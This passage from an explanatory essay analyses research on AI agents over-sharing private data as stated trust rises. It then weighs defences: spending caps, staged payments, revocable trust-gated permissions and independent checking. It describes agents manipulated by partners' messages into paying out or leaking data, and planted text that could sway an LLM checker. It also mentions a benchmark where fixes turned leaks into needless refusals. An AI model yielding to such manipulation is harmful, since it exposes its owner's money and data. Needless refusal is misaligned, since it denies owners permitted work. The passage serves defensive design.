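Over-sharing rose with trust for every model, and DeepSeek's also rose with trust under the other two programs. But the choice of program made a large difference. At low trust, DeepSeek shared too much in 12 per cent of conversations under AgentScope and 38 per cent under another program, AutoGen.

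The evidence for the rest of the argument is much weaker. Xu and colleagues quote success rates of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71 for Llama-3-8B. These are identical to its over-sharing rates, so they aren't separate evidence that trust helped the agents complete their tasks. The measure of excess authority, "authorisation drift", is the variance of the over-sharing rate across the three trust levels. It measures how strongly over-sharing depends on trust, not how often an agent did something it had no permission to do.

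The experiment also stated trust in the instructions, in phrases such as "you trust Jay very much", rather than letting it develop from evidence. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the door code. A manager who trusts that employee probably should share the code, but doing so counts as a leak under a strict measure of over-sharing. Part of the reported effect may therefore come from models following reasonable instructions.

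Other evidence suggests that a given model does face a conflict between being useful and limiting its exposure, but that a better model can reduce it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that on a test called PrincipalBench, changing a model's instructions or training mostly replaced leaks with needless refusals. In the marketplace, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation and, when it had good search results, came close to the best possible result for its customers.

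Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. One divided sensitive information among several agents so that none could reveal all of it, and the other added a guardian agent that checked each disclosure. At high trust, both reduced Llama-3-8B's over-sharing from 71 per cent to below 40 per cent, and DeepSeek's from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. Dividing the information slightly increased over-sharing at low trust, possibly because the agents had to exchange more messages.

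### Capping what one mistake can cost

Since even these defences often fail, an owner also needs limits that work when the agent has misjudged its partner completely. The simplest is a cap on spending. In the market for reports, a buyer that pays every seller gains an average of 2.0 per deal when 80 per cent of sellers are honest. Suppose that its owner has given it access to 600 and that, in 1 per cent of deals, a seller's message makes it pay out everything it can reach for nothing in return. If m is the share of deals in which this happens and K is the most the buyer can pay in one deal, its average result is

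(1 − m) × 2.0 − m × K

With no cap, K is 600 and the buyer loses an average of 4.02 per deal. A cap of 6, just enough for one report, turns this into a gain of 1.92.

| Most the buyer can pay per deal | Average result if 1% of deals go this way | Average result if 10% do | Share at which the buyer stops gaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (no cap) | −4.02 | −58.20 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 1.38 | −4.20 | 3.2% |
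| 6 | 1.92 | 1.20 | 25% |

The buyer doesn't need to know which sellers are manipulative, and its owner needs only a rough idea of how common they are. With a cap of 6, the buyer gains overall as long as fewer than a quarter of its deals end this way.

The payment system has to enforce the cap, because a seller could talk the agent out of a limit that exists only in its instructions. The cap should also apply to total spending over a day or week, because a cheat with fifty accounts could otherwise take 6 through each, or 300 in all. Such a limit also has to be low enough to prevent serious harm. In the network tests, a limit on actions stopped the circulating message, but only after all six agents had disclosed private data.

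Caps also block good deals. Suppose a large report costs 60, is worth 100 to the buyer, and comes from a seller that delivers 95 per cent of the time. Buying it would gain the buyer 35 on average, but a cap of 6 rules it out. The owner could approve such orders personally, which is practical if they are rare.

Private data can't be made secret again once an agent reveals it, whereas lost money can sometimes be recovered. The equivalent of a spending cap is to withhold private data from the agent. For example, an agent that has only a team's total salary cost cannot reveal what each member earns, whatever another agent asks it.

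### Delegating in stages

A buyer can also risk less by dividing a job into parts. Suppose the seller delivers the report in six parts, and the buyer pays 1 in advance for each. A seller that takes the first payment and disappears earns 1, the same as it would earn by delivering the whole report. It earns the most by delivering five parts, at a cost of 4.17, and taking the sixth payment without delivering the last part, which leaves it with 1.83. Dividing the job therefore reduces the extra profit from cheating from 5 to 0.83.

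Equal stages also avoid the weakness of a small test order, which a dishonest seller can fill before cheating on a large one. They work best when each part is useful by itself. If the first five parts are worthless without the conclusions in the sixth, a buyer cheated at the end still loses 6. But each stage gives the seller another chance to send a manipulative message, so the spending cap should stay in place throughout.

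### Permissions that an owner can take back

Many jobs require access as well as payment, for instance to a calendar or a database. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose giving agents short-lived permissions that depend on a constantly updated trust score. Their system rates each agent in five areas: whether its statements are reliable, whether it cooperates, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability, and its compliance with rules. Each rating resembles the beta formula with forgetting, except that a failure counts several times as much as a success. If a failure counts three times as much, an agent that passes a fraction ρ of its checks settles at a rating of

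ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ))

An agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks gets 0.75, and one that passes 30 per cent gets 0.13.

The system combines the five ratings so that the lowest has the most influence. With equal weights and the settings from Nipu and colleagues' simulation, the overall score is at most 1.31 times the lowest rating. An agent rated 0.3 for the reliability of its statements therefore can't score above 0.39, however cooperative it seems, and it loses every permission that requires a higher score.

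Nipu and colleagues prove this in general and say that it resolves the conflict between trust and exposure. The proof assumes that every area has a check that gives useful, if imperfect, evidence, that the designer knows which areas depend on which, and that the owner has set suitable thresholds. It also assumes that the agent's corruption has already lowered one of its ratings. A seller that passes every check until it steals keeps its permissions until then, like the seller that delivered 20 reports before it began to cheat. The system therefore still depends on judging the partner, although on more than one aspect.

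The only test was a numerical simulation without language models. An agent passed about 90 per cent of its checks for 80 steps. The reliability of its statements then fell to 30 per cent, while it stayed as cooperative as before. The system withdrew a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later. By the paper's formulas, three steps would typically lower the agent's rating for reliable statements only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so its overall score must already have been close to the threshold of 0.55. An honest agent with a few unlucky checks would probably have lost the permission too.

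A permission that expires when the job ends can limit the damage even if no one detects that the agent has been corrupted. If an agent can read one calendar for one hour, an attacker who corrupts it the next day gains nothing from that permission.

### Checking the result separately

The best protection is often to choose tasks whose results the agent can check. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that an agent can delegate a mathematical proof or formally verified code to a partner it doesn't trust at all, because a program can test the result. Open-ended research needs either a trusted partner or extensive supervision. They also recommend stricter limits on actions that can't be undone, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as writing a draft.

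Checking matters more in long chains of delegation. If one agent passes a job to a second, which passes it to a third, each may forward the request without asking whether it still makes sense. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context. The agent that wrote the friendly questionnaire could have asked why a stranger wanted to know about another agent's set-up.

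A market report is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than open-ended research. The buyer can't verify all of it without a lot of work, but it can look up some of the figures. Suppose a report contains 200 figures and the buyer checks ten at random. If a fifth of the figures are false, the buyer has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in twenty is false, the chance is about 40 per cent. The buyer has to choose the figures and the sources itself, because a seller that could choose them would direct it to the true ones, just as the three fake auditors sent agents to each other for confirmation. If a separate program does the checking and never reads the seller's messages, those messages can't influence the result. But if that program is also a language model, text planted in the report still might.
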